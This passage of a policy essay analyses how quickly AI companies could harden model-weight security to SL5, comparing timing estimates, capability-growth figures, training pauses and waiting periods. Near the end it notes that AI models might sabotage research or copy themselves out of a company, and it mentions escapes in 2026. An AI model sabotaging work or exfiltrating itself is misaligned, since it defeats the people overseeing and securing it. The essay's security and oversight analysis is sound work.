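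As part of the program, Nevo wants the government's defense research agency to develop ways to automatically rewrite insecure software and prove that it works as intended, because an AI company may depend on billions of lines of code. Other agencies would share military techniques for making hardware tamper-resistant, help companies screen staff, and map where AI components come from. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, using stolen logins, break-ins, and flaws unknown to the software's makers.

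The data centers would come in three steps. The government would first study whether an SL5 center was feasible and whether any existing site could become one. Small pilot centers, used only for inference, would follow. Full-size centers would come last, and the government would own and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the national laboratories.

Nevo puts the cost of the full-size centers at "tens of billions" but gives no itemized budget. That is a large sum for a security program but small compared with what companies spend. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that American operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers. It adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way to do it. Nevo also gives no dates for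 the steps, so the two to three years are how long agencies should prioritize the work, and the largest buildings might well take longer.

The pilot centers may be the most useful part for a harden-on-trigger plan. Nevo suggests that they could house a model whose danger became clear only after training. A company could then move the weights to a pilot center much faster than it could build one. But the pilots would be small, and a thief might already have a copy of the weights.

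### Arguments about a government-run project

The case for government involvement is partly about incentives. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone steals or sabotages a model, and that a company that pays for strong security alone falls behind its rivals. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said the estimate was not well calibrated. He thought existing incentives might be enough for companies to reach SL3, and for a few to reach SL4, but not SL5. Governments also have skills that are hard to buy, including experience running the operations that SL5 is supposed to stop.

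Some people want to go further and put the development of advanced AI under government control, in a "Manhattan Project for AI." That would remove the competition between American companies and could bring all the work into one secured site. Thiergart's objections suggest that the project would also adopt government practices. She said that strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much and, like Dean Ball, doubted that leading engineers would move somewhere remote. Government ownership also does not guarantee security, as the theft of the personnel office's records in 2015 showed.

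A government project would also face a technical problem that it could not solve by issuing orders. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights through its answers. Engineers know from decades of experience that a cryptographic key can sign millions of messages without leaking, but they have no comparable experience with AI models. A government could avoid the problem by keeping its model offline, but then the public could not use it.

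Nevo proposes a compromise in which the government builds a highly secure facility and companies supply the models. This avoids a full government takeover, but it still requires many agencies to cooperate on a schedule, which they did poorly when adopting zero-trust security.

### Estimates of where companies stand

The length of the climb to SL5 also depends on where companies start. The published estimates are few and informal.

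| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most companies between SL2 and SL3 | "Informed guess" by a former member of Anthropic's security team |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving into SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4; some much lower | Her own estimate |
| December 2026 | *Financial Times* | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Two unnamed people; Anthropic says the assessors lacked internal access |

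These estimates, which show almost no change in nearly three years, probably understate how much the leading companies have improved. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, and the company later introduced its ASL-3 controls. Each level covers a wide range, and three sources with different information could place the same company differently. The levels are also relative to attackers, so a company can improve its defenses and stay at SL3 if criminals improve as fast.

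Still, none of the three estimates places a company securely at SL4, and the newest is no higher than Thiergart's from 19 months earlier. If they are roughly right, a company aiming for SL5 by 2028 has to advance two full levels in one to two years.

### How far to trust the estimates

The timing estimates look inconsistent until one compares what they cover.

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
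| About 1 year (RAND, 2024) | Most of eight urgent measures, well short of SL5 |
| "E.g., five years" (RAND, 2024) | Developing and deploying defenses against the most capable attackers |
| 2028 or 2029 (SL5 Task Force) | Having the option of SL5 |
| 3 to 6 months (SL5 Task Force) | Activating SL5 after that preparation |
| 2 to 3 years (Nevo) | A government program to create the option |

Five years after RAND's study is 2029, which fits the Task Force's target. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups overlap. The Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND, and at least three of the experts RAND thanked by name also contributed to the draft standard.

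Many of these people also work in the field they say needs more investment. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's study, as the company's chief executive, and Irregular's chief technology officer contributed to the draft standard. The Task Force's purpose is to bring about SL5. Their work gives them a reason to stress the danger, but it doesn't clearly bias their time estimates in one direction. Advocates seeking funding have to present the work as slow enough to require an early start but quick enough to be worth funding, and an estimate of two to five years does both. AI company staff have a different interest because they would have to work under the restrictions, and more than half of RAND's experts worked or had worked at AI companies.

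People with no stake in the subject would probably know too little to make better estimates. The more serious weakness is that nobody can check these forecasts against a finished SL5 system. The nearest comparisons are large security programs with published schedules, and most of those, like the Army's harbor guns, ran late. Flank Speed finished early, but it used existing commercial products, whereas SL5 needs chips that no one sells yet. The estimates are therefore more likely to be too short than too long, unless AI does much of the engineering, which none of them explicitly includes.

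A pilot inference center would provide the first real measurement. Its builders could record how long each part took, and government hackers could then try to steal a worthless model from it.

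## Whether hardening can keep pace with AI progress

Estimates for reaching SL5 range from a few months, for a company that has prepared everything, to about five years for developing and installing the defenses. Whether either is quick enough depends on how much time the company has. A harden-on-trigger plan works only if

*warning time + deliberate delay ≥ remaining lead time*

Deliberate delay is the extra time a company gains by holding back its own models. The remaining lead time is the time needed to finish whatever part of the upgrade is incomplete when the trigger occurs.

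Suppose the unfinished work takes six months, tests give two months' warning, and the company postpones its next model by six weeks. The company then has about three and a half months to do six months of work, so the model will be weakly defended for about two and a half months. The table varies one of these three numbers at a time.

| Case | Remaining lead time | Warning time | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
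| Starting example | 6 months | 2 months | 1½ months | 2½ months late |
| Company did half the work beforehand | 3 months | 2 months | 1½ months | ½ month to spare |
| Trigger comes earlier | 6 months | 4½ months | 1½ months | Just in time |
| Company pauses for longer | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | Just in time |
| Managers take a month to decide | 6 months | 1 usable month | 1½ months | 3½ months late |
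| Upgrade is a two-year migration | 24 months | 2 months | 1½ months | 20½ months late |

A month counts the same whether it comes from early work, warning or a longer pause, but early work takes engineers' time, while a longer pause may lose the company its lead. In the last row, no likely warning or pause would be long enough, so the company has to start before the trigger.

The condition is a simplification. Half-finished defenses still stop some thieves, so finishing a few weeks late may do little harm. But finishing on time doesn't help if somebody has already copied the weights.

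### METR's growth figures

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's rate even though the tasks changed.

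If the rate held, time horizons would grow as follows during some typical lead times and delays.

| Period | Comparable case | Growth | A 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's training delay | 1.3 times | 35 hours |
| 6 months | The SL5 Task Force's goal for activating SL5 | 3 times | About 85 hours |
| 18 months | Building a secure facility | 32 times | About 860 hours, or five months of full-time work |
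| 24 months | Rebuilding most of Microsoft's signing system took somewhat longer | 100 times | About 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work |

Faster progress also shortens the warning that a safety margin provides. Suppose a company sets its trigger at a quarter of the time horizon it considers dangerous, giving it two doublings of warning. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so two doublings used to take more than a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, they take about seven months.

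A company that needs 18 months to harden its security would have to start when its models were at 1/32 of the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were tasks of 27 hours, that would be when models could handle tasks of about 50 minutes, roughly what they could do in March 2025. The company would struggle to persuade its board to pay for shielded buildings on that evidence.

### What a time horizon leaves out

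METR (2026) explained in January that a time horizon measures how much human labor a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually works much faster than the person. The estimates are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a likely range from under two hours to more than twenty.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate, an error that large amounts to more than four months of progress, twice the warning time in the starting example. Small errors in the rate also compound. If the doubling time were off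 by 10 percent in either direction, growth over 18 months could be anywhere from about 23 to 47 times.

Equal multiples don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which gives some support for comparing recent doublings with one another.

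A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are neater than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At METR's rate, horizons take about 18 months to grow 33-fold, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. If he is right, companies may have much more time than METR's rate implies before AI can run research projects by itself. The objection is weaker for hacking, because a model can usually check whether an attack has worked, much as it can check its answers on METR's tasks.

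Time horizons don't measure danger directly. Coaching someone to make a biological weapon takes knowledge of biology, and a model might gain that knowledge without getting better at long software projects. The value of stolen weights also depends on what the thief already has. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At METR's rate of growth, a Chinese thief would gain a model with a time horizon three to ten times as long as the best Chinese model's.

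That advantage would shrink as Chinese developers caught up, so a company might need to protect any one model from China for only about a year. That seems more manageable, but the company would have to protect its next model too. An old copy would also stay useful for much longer to a terrorist group that could never train such a model itself.

### Triggers that come late

Companies have mostly argued that their models are safe because they can't do certain dangerous things. That argument gets harder to make as models improve. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes a METR test in which AI researchers worked on difficult problems for eight hours. Language models did about as well as the researchers had in their first two hours. METR had spent months designing these day-long problems, and Painter expected that models might soon master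 them. Once a model passes every available test, the tests can no longer measure how close it is to being dangerous.

Painter also worried about how companies interpret their results. To show that a model lacks a capability, testers have to make the tasks harder until the model fails. A company that tests a model on some tasks and publishes the scores hasn't found the model's limit, though readers may think it has. He wanted outside researchers to check such claims, and suggested that companies might eventually have to base triggers on how people use a model or on reports of incidents. A trigger based on incidents would be easier to recognize, but it would come only after the capability had done some harm.

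Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, may provide an earlier signal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could then start its security work before the dangerous weights existed. But pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. It is also hard to tell which dangerous abilities a given loss corresponds to.

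Even specialists find the general trend hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five, and she thought her forecast was much too low. Her forecast now looks quite good against METR's November figure of 27 hours, although the new tasks are harder. A company that revised its security schedule each time would have gone from calm to alarm, and perhaps partway back, within a year.

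### Time lost in deciding

Managers can lose some of their warning time by arguing about whether the trigger has arrived. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why they might disagree in good faith. METR's staff had unusual access to the company, but much of the confidential evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts can't easily help settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors move faster.

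A company can save this time by agreeing beforehand that an unclear result counts as a trigger. This will cause some false alarms, which do little harm if the response is to finish a software inventory but a great deal if it is to stop training. A sensible plan might therefore set a low threshold for starting work that disrupts little and a higher one for halting research.

### Theft before the upgrade

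The risk of theft accumulates for as long as defenses are weak, but the timing condition treats weights as safe until a particular date. Suppose a foreign state has a 5 percent chance each month of copying the weights. In the starting example, the weights are exposed for two and a half months, so the chance of theft is about 12 percent. If the dangerous model already exists when the trigger arrives, the exposure lasts the full six months and the chance rises to 26 percent. Over a two-year migration, it would be about 71 percent.

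The 5 percent figure is invented, and assuming a constant monthly risk is probably too optimistic. The intruders at SolarWinds were inside for more than a year before anyone noticed. A spy who is already in the network can take the weights on the day they become valuable, and could learn which day that is from a public announcement that a model has reached a dangerous threshold.

Postponing the next model doesn't reduce this risk for models that already exist. Tests often detect a capability in a model that is already finished, so the warning time is zero or negative. Anthropic's trigger in May 2025, for example, concerned a model it was about to release.

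### Rivals that do not wait

A company that pauses may lose its lead to a rival with weaker security. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, one company could pause alone for long enough to cover the two-and-a-half-month shortfall in the starting example, but it might lose its whole lead. If all the American companies paused together, they might have 6 to 12 months before Chinese models caught up. Neither pause would be long enough for an 18-month construction project.

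Painter described a proposed escape clause for companies in this position. If a company believes that dangerous models are already widely available and that stopping would make matters worse, it may continue past its own limits. In return, it must tell the authorities that the risk has become intolerable, argue for government intervention, and be open with its employees and the public. Painter thought companies still needed to work out what would count as arguing for intervention. Without such details, the clause could excuse a company that had failed to prepare its security. Painter said slow progress on security was part of the reason companies needed the clause.

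A government could remove some of the pressure by making every company in the country wait. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, has published a plan for an international agreement, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. Lifland, who works there, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. His estimate mostly reflects how long he expects it to take to make very advanced AI trustworthy, so a slowdown only to improve security could be shorter.

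### Small companies

Company size also affects the lead time. Painter said some companies had reached the forefront of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. Somebody told him that implementing the security requirements might mean halting such a company's work and moving its whole staff onto security. Anthropic, by contrast, could reassign well over 100 people and keep doing research.

If a small company halted everything to upgrade its security, the delay would automatically last as long as the upgrade, and no new dangerous model would appear in the meantime. But the company might not survive the halt, and its founders would know this when deciding whether the trigger had arrived. Thirty AI researchers would also be slow at work they had never done. This is one secondhand remark, and a small company has fewer systems to move, but it suggests that a startup might be unable to meet a requirement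 designed for Anthropic as quickly as Anthropic could. Painter proposed making strong security much cheaper to install. A small company might also rent space in a secure data center, if one existed.

### AI as a security engineer

The most hopeful reply is that AI will also shorten the lead time as it becomes more dangerous. Much of a migration is software work, such as rewriting every program that uses an old login method. METR's tasks are also largely software, so a model that can handle tasks that take a person 27 hours could do many of these jobs, with thousands of copies working at once. Google needed years partly because engineers had to work out what each team needed, one team after another. A company with enough AI agents might examine every team's software in a week.

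The evidence that AI already speeds up security work is indirect. AI has helped people find many more software flaws, the Army built an AI tool to speed up its zero-trust work, and the agency that runs American background checks uses AI for small decisions. But finding flaws faster has so far left many maintainers with longer backlogs. METR estimated that AI had helped double the pace of progress on Anthropic's models, but the estimate doesn't measure how much faster the company's security team works.

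Even a very large speedup helps only with the work that AI can do. Suppose that three months of the six-month upgrade are software work and the other three go to deliveries, interviews and inspections. If AI does the software work five times as fast, it takes 18 days, and the whole upgrade takes 3.6 months. With two months' warning and a six-week delay, the company would miss its deadline by only a few days. If AI did the software work instantly, the upgrade would still take three months. AI would hardly speed up an 18-month building project or a new chip design, except by helping with the drawings.

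The company would also have to give AI agents control over the systems that protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count misbehaving AI models as a kind of insider threat, because a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at that threat. After the escapes of summer 2026, a cautious security team would want people to review important changes, which would use up some of the time the agents save. Attackers can use AI too, so the company may need stronger security by the time it finishes than it needed when it started.

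### What a pause gains

The simplest reply is that if the security upgrade needs another two months, the company can wait that long before training its next model. Amodei made this argument for the whole industry in September, calling for slower capabilities development so that risk prevention could catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can stop some kinds of training quickly.

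How much time a pause gains depends on what the company stops. Lifland's December 2026 analysis estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, assuming the company's other research continues. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay, but they don't suggest it is close to six weeks.

The gap between six weeks and three days makes sense because researchers keep improving their methods while pretraining waits, and can keep training existing models in other ways. When pretraining starts in January, the new model benefits from six more weeks of research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the same problem with a proposed limit on pretraining. Unused improvements would build up, and a company that resumed pretraining could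 quickly return to something close to its old path. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce an AI that can match the best human AI researchers. A thief could also steal the unused improvements, and a rule that protects only weights would not stop that.

Either figure can be right for the timing condition, depending on the concern. If the concern is the theft of one particular model, the full six weeks count, because delaying its training means its weights exist six weeks later. If the concern is the first time the company has a dangerous capability in any form, only two or three days count, and the starting example would be almost four months late.

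Forecasters expect more from a waiting period, during which a company doesn't use a newly finished model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both lengths with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development.

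| Measure | Forecast by | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Lifland | About 2 months for fully automated AI research; 3½ to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
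| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |

These forecasts come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland calls his figures for the longer waiting period highly uncertain. He also calls his assumptions generous, namely that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Waiting also leaves the finished weights on the company's disks, where a thief can take them on the first day.

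If the forecasts are roughly right, a 60-to-90-day waiting period plus a few months' warning would provide about enough time for a six-month activation, but not for a two-year migration. A complete halt to research would provide more time, but Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

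He is more willing to tie the length of a pause to the state of a company's defenses. Johnson reports that he would rather block the training and release of new models that lack matching safeguards than limit the computing power that companies use for research. Under such a rule, the delay would in principle last exactly as long as the upgrade. Lifland prefers limits on computing power, which don't require an official to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. That judgment would be difficult, given how long experts have disagreed about SL4 and SL5. But somebody would still have to estimate how long the slowest protections take, because a limit on computing power would have to be strict enough to leave time for them.

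### Starting the slow items early

A company can also prepare before any trigger arrives, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, so that it needs less lead time afterward. Painter found that if-then policies encouraged such preparation. Executives tend to see product development as central and security as secondary. Once a policy shows that weak security could delay the next model, he said, they hire more security staff.

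Starting early can take years off the schedule for chips, buildings, vetted staff and an inventory of what the company owns. The company would still have to make the final switch to SL5, and the goal of doing that in six months is untested.

Even if work starts now, SL5, the strictest protection, may come too late. Thiergart and colleagues say a main reason for a company to have SL5 is that it is approaching fully automated AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force hopes to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, SL5 could arrive in the same year as automated researchers or a year later.

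### Restrictions as a bridge

Restrictions are the only kind of protection that an organization can put fully in place on the day of the trigger. For example, according to Johnson, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back full internal use of a frontier model while the company improved its monitoring and controls.

In the starting example, the company could finish training, store the weights on disconnected machines for the two and a half months until its defenses are complete, and then start using the model. The plan would then meet its deadline without a longer warning or faster engineers. It would still depend on honest staff, uncompromised storage equipment and knowing where every copy is, which are slow to arrange. The company would also have to leave its most valuable model unused while competitors used theirs. That wait may be bearable, since it is close to the waiting period that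 Amodei wants the law to impose, but a two-year wait for a migration would leave the company with an obsolete model.
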